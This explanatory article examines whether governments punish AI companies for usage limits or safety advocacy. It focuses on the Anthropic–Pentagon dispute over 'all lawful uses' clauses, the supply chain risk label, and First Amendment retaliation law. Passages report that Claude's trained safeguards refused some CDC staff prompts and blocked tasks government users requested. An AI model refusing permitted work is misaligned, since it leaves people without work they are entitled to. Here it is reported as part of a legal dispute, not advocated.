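# Do governments punish AI companies for setting safety limits or supporting regulation?

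## What the question asks and the background it needs

Governments buy artificial intelligence from private companies. Much of it now consists of large language models, which learn patterns from vast amounts of text and can then answer questions, write software or carry out tasks with little supervision. Some developers limit what customers may do with their models, and some also campaign for laws that would bind the whole industry. Officials who want the models without the limits, or who dislike the campaigning, can punish these companies in various ways. The question is whether they do, and for which of these reasons.

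In February 2026 the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025) demanded that Anthropic let the military use its Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. President Donald Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply chain risk, a legal designation for suppliers whose products someone might subvert or manipulate. Two courts have since disagreed about the government's reason. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising it. In September the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court, considered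 a parallel label under a different statute and found in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term.

### How AI reaches government users

An agency can obtain the same model by several routes, and the route determines who has a contract with whom. The simplest is a direct agreement. According to the District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic a two-year deal worth up to $200 million in July 2025. In August the company announced an arrangement to supply all three branches of government through the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for other federal agencies. Permission to work on classified projects takes longer to get. Anthropic received its Top Secret facility clearance after 18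 months of vetting.

Other sales go through intermediaries. From March 2025, Pentagon users reached Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national security customers, through partner companies' platforms. Defence contractors build Claude into products they sell to the government, or use it to make those products. The Pentagon and the cloud providers, which rent out the computers that run the models, test each new version before anyone uses it in operations. Once a model is on a Pentagon system, Anthropic cannot alter it, switch it off or see what users type.

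The law firm Baker Botts, in *GSA's New AI Clause*, gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document-analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The tool depends on another company's model, which the seller uses under standard online terms it had no chance to negotiate. The department's contract is with the seller. A developer's rules therefore reach many government users through intermediaries, and a government that wants to remove a developer from its systems also has to deal with those intermediaries.

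### Usage policies, model safeguards and "all lawful uses"

A usage policy is a set of contract terms listing what an AI company's customers may not do with its model. Model safeguards are limits in the model itself or in the software around it, such as a trained refusal or a filter that blocks certain requests. A customer who violates a usage policy breaches the contract, but the model may well still do what the customer asks unless a safeguard prevents it. Safeguards apply regardless of what the customer has agreed to.

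Anthropic's usage policy contained its two bans, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. The version for Pentagon work was looser than the one for ordinary customers and allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but it always included both bans. The District Court for the Northern District of California called these restrictions "a purely contractual limit", because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see what the Pentagon did.

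In 2025, a safeguard caused Anthropic's ordinary commercial model to refuse some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. The incident did not involve a contract dispute. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission, and nothing in the court record suggests that the CDC was unhappy with how the company resolved the problem.

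An all-lawful-uses clause is a contract term that lets the government use a model for anything the law permits, even if the supplier's usage policy forbids it. The government's own lawyers initially decide what the law permits. How much the supplier gives up depends on how well the law covers the use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address", so a promise to stay within the law would not resolve the company's concern about surveillance. The Pentagon's case for the clause is that elected governments answer for military decisions, and that a commander cannot plan around a private firm's terms of service.

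Hegseth made the clause general policy on January 9, 2026, when he told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. *Guidance Department of War AI Strategy*, a summary by Carahsoft, which resells technology to government, gives the deadline as 180 days. On the civilian side, GSA drafted its own clause early in 2026, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It would have given the government a licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" and, according to Baker Botts, overridden any conflicting commercial terms. The 200-person company would then have had to answer for an upstream developer whose terms it could not change. GSA's June draft dropped the sweeping licence, as the law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

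A contract clause that permits every lawful use doesn't change the model itself, which may still refuse some lawful requests. An argument about contract terms can therefore spread to the model's safeguards, as it did in the Anthropic case. The D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's decision partly because restrictions inside Claude had more than once stopped it from performing tasks that government users requested.

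### Three things a government might punish

A company can provoke a government by refusing to allow a particular use of its products, by adding or keeping limits in them, or by advocating regulation. Companies that do one often do the others, so it helps to imagine a company doing them one at a time.

Suppose a firm called Larkfield sells a language model to its country's army and police. The police ask to run the model over the private messages of everyone in a city. Larkfield's managers think the project would probably lead to a lawsuit, so they decline it in a private letter. This is only a refusal, because the model has no special safeguards and the managers have never commented on AI law.

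In another version of the story, Larkfield accepts every contract, with an all-lawful-uses clause in each, and stays out of politics. But it has trained its model never to explain how to grow dangerous viruses, so the model will not answer questions from an army laboratory that works on vaccines. Any dispute would be about the product rather than the company's contracts or politics.

In the last version of the example, Larkfield's model has no such limits and the company turns down no work. But its chief executive testifies in parliament for a bill that would require safety tests before any new model goes on sale. A minister who opposes the bill might want to punish Larkfield for the testimony, even though the army gets everything it wants from the company.

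If the army dropped Larkfield the following week, the three versions would call for three different explanations. Real cases are rarely so easy to separate. A company that refuses a use usually has to say why, and once the refusal is public, the explanation becomes part of a political debate. *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026), a post on the legal blog Dorf on Law, distinguishes refusal from speech in principle, arguing that punishing a company for declining to take part in something is not automatically punishing it for speech. But the post finds signs of hostility to speech in this case, in the insults that Trump and Hegseth aimed at the company's views. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group, makes a different distinction in its *Amicus curiae brief in support of plaintiffs motion for summary judgment* (2026), between the design of Claude's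 safeguards and Anthropic's speech about that design, and argues that each deserves protection.

Advocacy can mean supporting a bill or publicly criticising a ministry that is the company's customer, and a government might tolerate one but resent the other.

### What a government can do as a customer and as a sovereign

Like any customer, a government that dislikes a supplier's terms can stop buying, let a contract lapse, ask for different terms next time or go to a competitor. These choices are not necessarily punishment, even when they cost the supplier a great deal of money. The District Court for the Northern District of California ruled against the Pentagon on most points but treated the Pentagon's freedom to choose its AI vendor as beyond dispute. Amodei had offered to help move the Pentagon off Claude if it wanted another supplier.

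Governments also have powers that ordinary customers lack. They can give a company an official label that warns others away from it, ban its products, forbid third parties to deal with it, investigate it, or compel it to supply what it would rather not. Several of these powers came up within days in the Anthropic dispute. At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth threatened the company with the supply chain label or, alternatively, the Defense Production Act, which he said the Pentagon might use to make Anthropic provide its services without the restrictions. Three days later he announced that no company doing business with the US military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", which on its face covered dealings unrelated to defence.

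A company may fear both compulsion and punishment, but they serve different purposes. A government forces a company to supply a product because it wants the product, whereas it punishes a company to change how that company, or others watching, behave.

Anthropic stood to lose much more from the government's actions as a sovereign than from losing it as a customer. The July 2025 agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, while Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The company had an incentive to make that estimate large, but the loss would exceed the value of the agreement even if the estimate were several times too high.

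Even so, it can be hard to tell a purchasing decision from a punishment. An order that all federal agencies stop using a product is formally a purchasing decision, but no single agency buying for its own needs would make it. And because other companies build models into their products, a military with sound reasons to avoid a developer has to keep it out of contractors' work as well as stop signing contracts with it. A ban on using Claude in products for the Pentagon fits that purpose, but a ban on all business with Anthropic goes well beyond it.

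### Four claims of different strength

The claim that governments punish AI companies for their safety limits can mean several things, and evidence that is enough to support one meaning may be irrelevant to another.

The most modest claim is that a government once punished one AI company. Supporting it requires a record of what the government did, which can come from orders, letters and official posts, and some reason to regard the act as a penalty rather than a precaution. That reason has to come from comparing the measure with the danger that supposedly justified it. The danger looks less real if officials call a supplier a threat but keep trying to buy from it, and the California court emphasized that the Pentagon was still negotiating with Anthropic the day after the formal designation. A precaution is more believable if the product has failed government users, or if a buyer has grounds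 to doubt that it will work when needed. The D.C. Circuit gave weight to evidence of that kind.

A stronger claim is that the government acted because of the company's limits. A harsh measure does not prove this, because the claim is about motive. Useful evidence includes the order of events, what officials wrote to one another before they acted, and above all how the government treated a similar company that did not insist on the same limits. It also matters whether officials objected to the limits in the company's contract or to the refusals trained into its model. A good test would be a company that signed a clause allowing all lawful uses but kept its trained refusals. If officials left that company alone, the first company's refusal to sign would look like the reason for the government's action.

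The claim that the government acted because of the company's advocacy needs evidence that officials would have behaved differently had the company refused in silence. Timing alone can mislead. The D.C. Circuit's majority, in a passage reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), observed that Anthropic had argued for AI safety since its founding and that the Pentagon took no action against it in 2024 or 2025. The California court pointed instead to the single day between Amodei's public statement of February 26 and the government's announcements. But that statement was both a final refusal and public criticism, so its date cannot show which of the two provoked the response. Companies that lobbied hard and refused nothing, or that refused and kept quiet, would provide better evidence. Further court proceedings may also provide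 some. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought in late November that it probably would.

Limits and advocacy can both have played a part. Officials have mixed motives like anyone else, and different officials may have had different ones.

The most ambitious claim is that such punishment is a pattern. A single case cannot establish that, however well documented. Showing a pattern requires counting companies that refused, kept limits or spoke out, under more than one government, including those that faced no consequences. The count is difficult because blacklistings get wide news coverage, while a refusal that an agency accepted without objection may never become public. A list drawn from news reports will therefore make punishment look more common than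 it is. The opposite error is also possible, since a company that gave way at the first hint of trouble leaves no punishment to count. Governments might also punish one kind of behaviour and not another, for example by routinely penalising refusals while ignoring testimony in favour of regulation.

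## What counts as retaliation

A government retaliates when it harms a person or company for something they had a right to say or do. Whether an act is retaliation depends on the government's reason for it, so an act that is ordinary business in one case can be retaliation in another. In *Hartman v. Moore* (2006), a case about a supplier that had lobbied against the Postal Service's plans, the U.S. Supreme Court's majority wrote that some official acts against a speaker "might well be unexceptionable if taken on other grounds".

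### Where retaliation ends

A customer's decision not to buy is easy to mistake for retaliation. Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary firm that sells a language model to its country's army and police, forbids mass surveillance in its contracts. The police want to use the model for that, so they go to a competitor. This isn't retaliation, because Larkfield lost the sale over terms that didn't suit the buyer. Now suppose the police like both the product and the terms, but let the contract lapse because Larkfield's chief executive testified for a safety bill. This is retaliation, even though the police had no obligation to renew, because the testimony was their reason. The US Supreme Court applied the same principle when a towing company accused the city of Northlake of using city work to coerce political support. It held that the city needed "some justification beyond dislike of the individual's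 political association", according to the ruling's text on FindLaw.

Compulsion is harder to separate from punishment, because officials often compel by threatening to punish. The army might, for example, tell Larkfield to remove a safeguard by Friday or lose its export licence. Until Friday, the army is using the threat to get the model it wants. If Larkfield refuses and loses the licence, the army still doesn't have that model, and the loss has become a penalty for refusing. One useful test is whether the harm would stop if the company gave in. A daily fine that ends when the company complies is mainly compulsion, but a ban that continues after it complies is hard to explain as compulsion.

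Law enforcement poses a different problem, because a company that annoys the government may also have broken the law. *Hartman* illustrates this. William Moore ran Recognition Equipment, which had received about $50 million from the Postal Service to develop a machine that read several lines of an address at once. Postal officials preferred nine-digit zip codes, which a simpler machine could read from a single line. Moore lobbied Congress against the nine-digit codes, allegedly after the Postmaster General had asked him to keep quiet. In 1985 the Postal Service decided to use multiline readers but gave the order, worth between $250 million and $400 million, to a competitor. Postal inspectors then investigated Moore and his company over alleged kickbacks and their role in the search for a new Postmaster General. A prosecutor brought charges in 1988. After six weeks of trial, the judge acquitted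 the defendants, citing a "complete lack of direct evidence" against them.

Moore sued the inspectors, saying they had engineered the prosecution to punish his lobbying. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that he had to prove the charges had lacked probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds. In most retaliation cases, the official with the grudge also takes the action. Here, the inspectors had the alleged grudge but a prosecutor decided to bring the charges, and courts presume that prosecutors decide properly. Proving a lack of probable cause helps connect the inspectors' motive to the prosecutor's decision. Ginsburg (2006) dissented in *Hartman v. Moore*, noting that the appeals court had found evidence of a retaliatory motive close to a "smoking gun".

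The rule can exclude real retaliation, because the claim fails if there are reasonable grounds for a charge, even when the investigators would never have opened a file on a company that had stayed quiet. Outside court, one can still ask whether officials pursued other firms that did the same thing but had not criticised anyone.

Hostile words alone are not retaliation. If a minister calls Larkfield's managers traitors, the firm may lose some customers, but officials are allowed to argue with their critics, and the minister has used no power of office. The insult may become evidence of motive if an official act follows. Some words, however, are official acts in themselves. The August ruling for Anthropic, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), recalls *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), about a law under which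 officials could post public notices that named people as excessive drinkers and barred anyone from selling them liquor. *Constantineau* concerned the right to fair procedure rather than free speech, but it illustrates the distinction because the notices changed what shopkeepers could lawfully do.

### The First Amendment test

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from abridging freedom of speech. Courts have long held that this covers reprisals as well as censorship, because reprisals discourage people from exercising the right. Both companies and individuals can sue under it. In federal courts in the western states, including California, a company claiming retaliation must prove three elements.

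A company claiming retaliation must first show that it did something the Constitution protects. Speech on matters of public concern gets the strongest protection, and a government department's policy is plainly such a matter. A company doesn't lose its right to discuss government policy by having a commercial interest in it, but the question is harder when the company is also bargaining with the department. Government lawyers told the California court that Anthropic's case involved no protected speech because everything the company had said was connected to a contract. The judge disagreed and relied on *Janus* (2018), in which the Supreme Court treated a public-sector union's bargaining over employee benefits as a matter of great public concern.

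The company must then show that the government's act would deter "a person of ordinary firmness" from continuing to speak. This standard is objective, so a firm that kept giving interviews after the government cancelled all its licences can still win. But a minor slight, such as an unreturned phone call, isn't enough, even if it silences an unusually nervous firm. The D.C. Circuit words the test slightly differently, requiring a "materially adverse action" (September opinion, reprinted by Reason). The difference didn't affect Anthropic, since both courts accepted that the government's measures were serious enough.

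Finally, the speech must have been a substantial motivating factor in the government's conduct, though not necessarily the only one. Officials rarely write down that they are punishing someone for an opinion, so courts rely on circumstantial evidence, such as a short gap between the speech and the act, or officials' stated dislike of the speech. Neither is conclusive, since the officials may have had other reasons for acting. The two courts disagreed on this element when they considered Anthropic's claims.

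### What the government would have done anyway

Someone who proves that their speech played a part can still lose the case, because the government may have had another reason that was enough by itself. In the standard example, an Ohio school board declined to rehire a teacher who had told a radio disc jockey about the school's new dress code and had also made obscene gestures at school (JURIST, *Mt. Healthy's Enduring Commitment to First Amendment Rights on Campus*, 2013). The board gave both incidents as its reasons. The Supreme Court required the teacher to show that his conduct was constitutionally protected and had been a motivating factor in the decision. Once a plaintiff shows this, the defendant has to show that the harm would have happened even without any violation of the First Amendment, as a federal appeals court explained in a 2011 opinion (Justia, 2011).

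This is the same-decision test. It lets a government end a contract over bad work if it would have done so even without the supplier's criticism, however much it resented that criticism. Without the test, a supplier about to lose its contract for bad work could protect itself by criticising the ministry first.

The government has to show that it would have taken the same action anyway, not just that it could have. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California took this distinction from an earlier appeals court ruling, *CarePartners v. Lashway* (2008). Suppose the army cancels Larkfield's contract a week after the chief executive's testimony and points to three late deliveries. The contract allows cancellation after one, so the army could have cancelled. But if it has put up with worse delays from four other suppliers, and from Larkfield the year before, it probably would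 not have cancelled without the testimony. A cancellation letter drafted a month before the testimony would be evidence that it would have.

Governments sometimes win under this test. In *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump* (2026), a union federation challenged an executive order as retaliatory. The talking points issued with the order included hostile remarks, but the order itself did not, and it had a legitimate basis in national security. The appeals court found that the president would have issued the order anyway. The California court distinguished this case from Anthropic's.

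The test also applies to each disputed act separately. Suppose the army proves that it would have cancelled Larkfield's contract over the late deliveries. If it also told every bank in the country to close Larkfield's accounts, it would need another reason for that, because the late deliveries explain only the cancellation.

In one situation, the test excludes acts that most people would probably call punishment. If an official acts out of spite but also has a sound reason that would have led to the same act, the government wins, because the target is no worse off than it would have been under an official with no grudge.

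### When the government is the customer

A government may restrict speech by its employees and contractors that interferes with its work. In *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), a school board had dismissed a teacher for writing a public letter that criticised its handling of money. The case gave its name to a balancing test in which courts weigh the speaker's interest in discussing public matters against the government's interest in running its services effectively.

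The Supreme Court extended the test to contractors in 1996, in a case about Keen Umbehr, who hauled trash for Wabaunsee County, Kansas. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr*, he repeatedly accused the county's three commissioners of illegal and improper conduct, at their meetings and in local newspapers. They ended his contract. A brief by the U.S. Department of Justice argued that the Constitution forbade the county to do this in retaliation for his speech. The court agreed that the First Amendment protects contractors. According to its summary on FindLaw, the extent of that protection depends on weighing the government's interests as a contracting party.

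The justices sent the case back without declaring Umbehr the winner. Waste360's *Contractor Wins Free Speech Debate* describes what each side then had to show. Umbehr had to prove more than that he had criticised the commissioners before they ended his contract. The county could answer that it had other reasons, or it could concede that his speech was the reason and argue that its legitimate interests outweighed his rights. The second defence makes a contractor's protection weaker than an ordinary citizen's. If Larkfield's chief executive kept telling reporters that the army's software would fail in battle, and soldiers stopped using it, the army might be able to drop the company for saying so.

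The *Pickering* balancing test, which is more lenient toward the government, applies only to a government's decisions to make or end contracts. The California court held that the measures against Anthropic went well beyond this, since they included an order to third parties. The government's lawyer conceded that *Pickering* covers only decisions to keep or end contracts.

Lawyers who side with Anthropic disagree about how free the government is, even as a customer, to drop a contractor. Calvert (2026), in *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks*, thought that Trump and Hegseth could simply have ended the contract and moved on. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE, 2026), in a brief filed jointly with EFF, the libertarian Cato Institute and others, called even the loss of the contract suspect if the motive was retaliation. FIRE's position is closer to the rule in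 *Umbehr*, under which the government may not withhold a benefit because of someone's speech, even if that person isn't entitled to the benefit. Still, a company that sued over the loss of a contract alone would face the balancing test and might well lose.

### Pressure through other businesses

A government can also hurt a critic indirectly by pressuring the firms that the critic depends on. *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* concerned this method. Maria Vullo headed the New York agency that regulates banks and insurers. FIRE's *Good day for freedom of expression and rule of law* recounts allegations that she disliked the association's advocacy of gun rights and pressed insurance companies to cut ties with it. She also allegedly met the insurer Lloyd's of London in 2018 to discuss her views on gun control. The insurers had reason to listen because her agency had authority over their business.

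The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the association on May 30, 2024. According to SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*, the Court held that the association had plausibly alleged that Vullo violated the First Amendment by coercing companies she regulated into ending their business with it, in order to punish or suppress its advocacy. A government also cannot defend itself by saying that it only interfered with commerce. The California court cited *Vullo* to show that an attack on a speaker's "business practices and relationships" can still be an attack on speech.

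This matters for a secondary boycott, in which a government orders third parties to stop all business with the target. A defence contractor that drops an AI supplier because of such an order may have no opinion of the supplier's views. It is protecting its contracts, much as the insurers allegedly protected their licences.

The justices in *Vullo* were reviewing a decision to dismiss the lawsuit, so they assumed that the allegations were true, as The Regulatory Review's *A Unanimous Court Sides with the NRA in Free Speech Case* (2024) stresses. They did not find that Vullo had done what the association accused her of. The reason for the pressure also matters. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, in a concurring passage that the FIRE brief quotes, noted that Vullo's alleged conduct might be legitimate "if not done for retaliatory reasons". A regulator may tell insurers to drop an illegal product,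 and a military may tell contractors to keep an insecure component out of its equipment.

### Whether refusing a contract term is speech

All of this assumes that the target did something the First Amendment protects. An AI company clearly does so when it publishes an essay or testifies to a legislature, but this is much less clear when it only declines to sign a clause.

Michael Dorf, a law professor, argues on the blog Dorf on Law that such a refusal is not speech. He imagines a company called Humane Traps that sells traps to the national parks for catching wolves and coyotes alive, so that rangers can move them to places where they have become scarce. The contract allows no other use. The parks service then asks for the right to use the traps for any lawful purpose. The company suspects that the service wants to kill the animals to benefit nearby ranchers, so it refuses, and the government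 penalises it.

Dorf argues that only speech can trigger a free-speech claim, and that refusing to take part in something is conduct, even if a company refuses because of a moral opinion and announces that opinion as it refuses. Turning down a contract term that would permit a use is a refusal to take part in that use, so a government that penalises only the refusal has punished conduct. To support the claim that refusal is conduct, Dorf cites the companies and religious orders that objected to providing insurance for contraception. They expressed strong views, but they relied chiefly on a statute protecting religious freedom and not on their right to free speech.

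The argument depends mostly on that middle premise, which is sound as a general rule. American courts treat some conduct as expression, such as burning a flag, but an onlooker can see what flag burning is meant to convey. A company that declines a clause in a private letter might be acting on ethics, price or fear of lawsuits. Someone usually has to explain which, and the speech is then that explanation rather than the refusal itself.

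Dorf sees a possible exception for language models. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court sided with a website designer who did not want to make wedding sites for same-sex couples, so a person or firm that objects to creating custom expression can raise a free-speech claim. Unlike a trap, which is a physical machine, a model like Claude is, in Dorf's words, "in a sense built out of expression", including the written constitution of values that Anthropic trains it on. Dorf did not know enough about the military versions of Claude to say whether such a claim would succeed, and he noted that Anthropic's complaint had not made one.

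In their joint brief, FIRE, EFF and other groups go further. They argue that people at Anthropic make editorial decisions when they choose the data and principles that shape what Claude will write and what it will refuse. They rely on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court compared online platforms' selection of content to the work of editors, and on a later appeals court ruling that draws a similar comparison for algorithms. If a safeguard is an editorial decision, a government that demands its removal is demanding that the company produce speech it rejects. The groups compare this to making a newspaper print an article, and they cite *Barnette* (1943), in which the Supreme Court held that schools could not make pupils salute the flag. On this view, Dorf's middle premise fails for AI companies because they are refusing to speak when they refuse to remove a safeguard.

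The argument is strongest for a model that writes text and has learned not to write certain things. It is weaker for a usage policy, which limits what customers do with the product, just as the trap seller's contract did. The joint brief answers that Anthropic's policy reinforces the choices built into the model and reflects the same values. But a policy can express values, as the trap seller's contract also did, without every refusal to change it being speech. The argument is also hard to apply to one of the brief's own examples, in which Claude sifts intelligence, chooses targets and weapons, and launches missiles with no human involved, because a missile launch does not seem to express the software developer's opinion.

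The theory also has a drawback for people who want AI regulated. If training a model is protected expression, a law that requires safeguards may be as suspect as a ministry's demand to remove them. The joint brief quotes the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, who wrote that requiring companies to train models on particular constitutional principles "could be viewed as a form of compelled speech". A company that won on this ground might weaken the legal basis for rules it supports.

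Neither court needed the theory to decide Anthropic's case. The California court found that the company's public statements and what it told officials to explain its limits were protected speech. The D.C. Circuit treated the company's refusal to accept a term as separate from its support for regulation, which fits Dorf's view of refusals.

Dorf has no doubt that the government in his story retaliated, but he denies that it retaliated for speech. He adds that governments should not treat principled companies this way, whatever the First Amendment says. Officials can thus punish a company for what it does about safety without breaking free-speech law. Other legal protections may still apply, such as a statute that restricts the use of a damaging label, or the right to a hearing before the government imposes it. Conversely, a company that a minister punishes for a rude interview may have a good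 First Amendment claim even if nobody in government objects to its safety limits.

A ruling on speech can therefore leave open whether a government punishes safety limits. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon acted over a refused contract term, which counters the charge that it retaliated for advocacy. But the finding also means that a limit on use triggered the Pentagon's response, and it does not settle whether that response was a penalty or a precaution.

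## What happened between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies used Claude for most of a year before the Pentagon objected to Anthropic's limits. They started in November 2024, through the data-analysis company Palantir, according to the California court's March opinion (*Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*). Anthropic's bans on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare applied throughout.

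While those bans were in force, the Pentagon kept giving the company more access. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency granted the Top Secret clearance. In June 2025 the Pentagon and GSA approved Claude for their most sensitive unclassified computing, and the Pentagon reached its direct agreement with Anthropic in July. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing in the government's records from before March 2, 2026 that identified Anthropic as a possible supply chain risk. Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public-sector business, said in a sworn declaration that, apart from the argument over restrictions, government customers had only praised Claude's performance. Ramasamy had an interest in saying so, but the government offered little to contradict this beyond one episode at the CDC.

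The Pentagon first demanded that Anthropic remove the bans when the two sides began planning a much larger deployment. It could have tolerated the bans for early projects and still found them unacceptable for wider use.

### The negotiations

In fall 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. Officials said Anthropic would have to drop all its usage restrictions and let the Pentagon, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic's lawyers date the demand to September, according to Bot Mutiny's report on the company's latest court filing, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two bans.

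From December 4, 2025 to March 4, 2026, Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, argued about those two bans by email and exchanged draft contract language. Amodei's objection to lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine kills without a human deciding that it should, was technical. Anthropic's testing suggested that Claude could not yet fight this way reliably, and a mistake could kill people. His objection to surveillance was partly technical, because Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, but he also argued that the law had not caught up with AI.

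In a January 15 email, Amodei presented the limits as advice from people who knew the model's weaknesses, and denied "second-guessing" the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. But Anthropic also told the court that giving up the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". A buyer who heard both explanations might doubt that better test results alone would end the dispute.

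Michael held that the Pentagon should decide how to use the model within the law. In one email he referred to "the threat environment" and asked Anthropic to trust the Pentagon and its principle of allowing all lawful uses. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, described the private exchanges as consistently respectful.

The two sides were less polite in public. Pete Hegseth's memorandum of January 9, which made the all-lawful-uses clause general policy, had a subsection headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The same month, Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against some uses of AI by democratic governments, including in surveillance and autonomous weapons. He returned to the subject in a New York Times interview on February 12. News stories about the negotiations quoted Hegseth as saying the Pentagon would not use models "that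 won't allow you to fight wars". In their emails, both Michael and Amodei mentioned the "noise" in the press, and Amodei complained about public statements by senior officials. The stories relied partly on unnamed "people familiar with the matter", so they don't establish which side first took the dispute to reporters.

### The ultimatum

On February 24, Amodei and Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, met Hegseth. According to Heck, whose account the government has not disputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He added that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He did not suggest that Claude was unsafe or insecure.

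Hegseth then gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he said, the Pentagon would immediately label it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, or any other agency. As an alternative, he threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have meant treating Claude as essential to national security.

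Amodei publicly refused on February 26, writing in a company statement that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. He accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and said Anthropic had never objected to particular military operations. But he argued that a few uses of AI could undermine democratic values, and that today's technology could not safely handle some others.

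Donald Trump announced the government's response at 3:47 p.m. the next day, a little over an hour before the deadline. On Truth Social, he ordered every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies that already relied on it, such as the Pentagon, six months to phase it out. He accused a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" of trying to make the military obey its terms of service instead of the Constitution. He threatened to use the full power of the presidency against Anthropic, with "major civil and criminal consequences", if it did not help during the phase-out.

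Hegseth posted on X around the time the deadline expired. He accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" and of trying to force the military into submission with the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He repeated the Pentagon's demand for full access to the models for every lawful purpose. He also directed the Pentagon to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, announced the ban on military contractors doing business with the company, and called the decision "final". Anthropic was to keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months.

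### How the government carried out the orders

Civilian agencies began cutting ties with Anthropic within hours, although they had no part in the negotiations. GSA took Anthropic's models off USAi, its service for other agencies, and said it stood with the president against attempts "to politicize work dedicated to America's national security". The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP" and remove it as a subcontractor, "[p]er POTUS". The director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency announced on X that the agency was ending all use of Anthropic's products, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did the same for the Treasury the following Monday.

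Other agencies took various steps to stop using Anthropic's AI. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a pending request to authorise a Claude model. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the US nuclear arsenal, told its teams to pause work it funded that used Anthropic's AI, and sent the company stop-work orders. Homeland Security prepared firewall blocks, and the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended Claude "until further guidance". Anthropic later conceded that it had no evidence of any such action by the Social Security Administration, the Federal Reserve's board or the National Endowment for the Arts. Agencies that gave a reason usually cited the president's order. The court found no sign that they had separately discovered anything wrong with Claude.

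The Pentagon's formal paperwork came after the announcement. Michael's memorandum explaining the risk is dated March 2, one business day after Hegseth's post. On March 3, Hegseth signed a determination under Section 3252, a law that lets the Pentagon keep risky suppliers out of sensitive military systems. That day he also made one under Section 4713, a broader 2018 law, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic received notice on March 4.

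Only one document in the California record supports the label and predates February 27. It is a preliminary due diligence report by an outside vendor, dated February 26, two days after Hegseth threatened to apply the label. Judge Lin found that the report contained no evidence of the risks the Pentagon later described.

The formal determinations were narrower than Hegseth's post. The Section 3252 letter barred Anthropic from supplying national security systems as a contractor or subcontractor, but it did not bar defence contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised the wider ban in Hegseth's post. But Hegseth never withdrew the ban, and the lawyers would not agree to an injunction against it.

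The Pentagon's chief information officer then issued a memorandum telling military departments and offices to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems within 180 days and to write the ban into current and future contracts. The California court dates the memorandum March 5. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the D.C. Circuit's opinion, gives March 6. The two accounts otherwise match, so they almost certainly describe the same document.

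### The Pentagon's grievances and Anthropic's replies

Michael, who wrote the four-page memorandum, was also the official negotiating with Anthropic, so he knew the company's conduct directly but had a stake in the dispute. He wrote that a "potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" had turned into an unacceptable threat to national security. He said this happened because Anthropic, during the talks, had insisted on terms stricter than the law, asked for a role in approving operations, used the negotiations for publicity, and questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Government lawyers made a similar argument to the D.C. Circuit in May. In a brief quoted by Law & Crime, they said the assessment rested on "concrete concerns" about Anthropic's behaviour over several months and on the government's earlier experience with its model.

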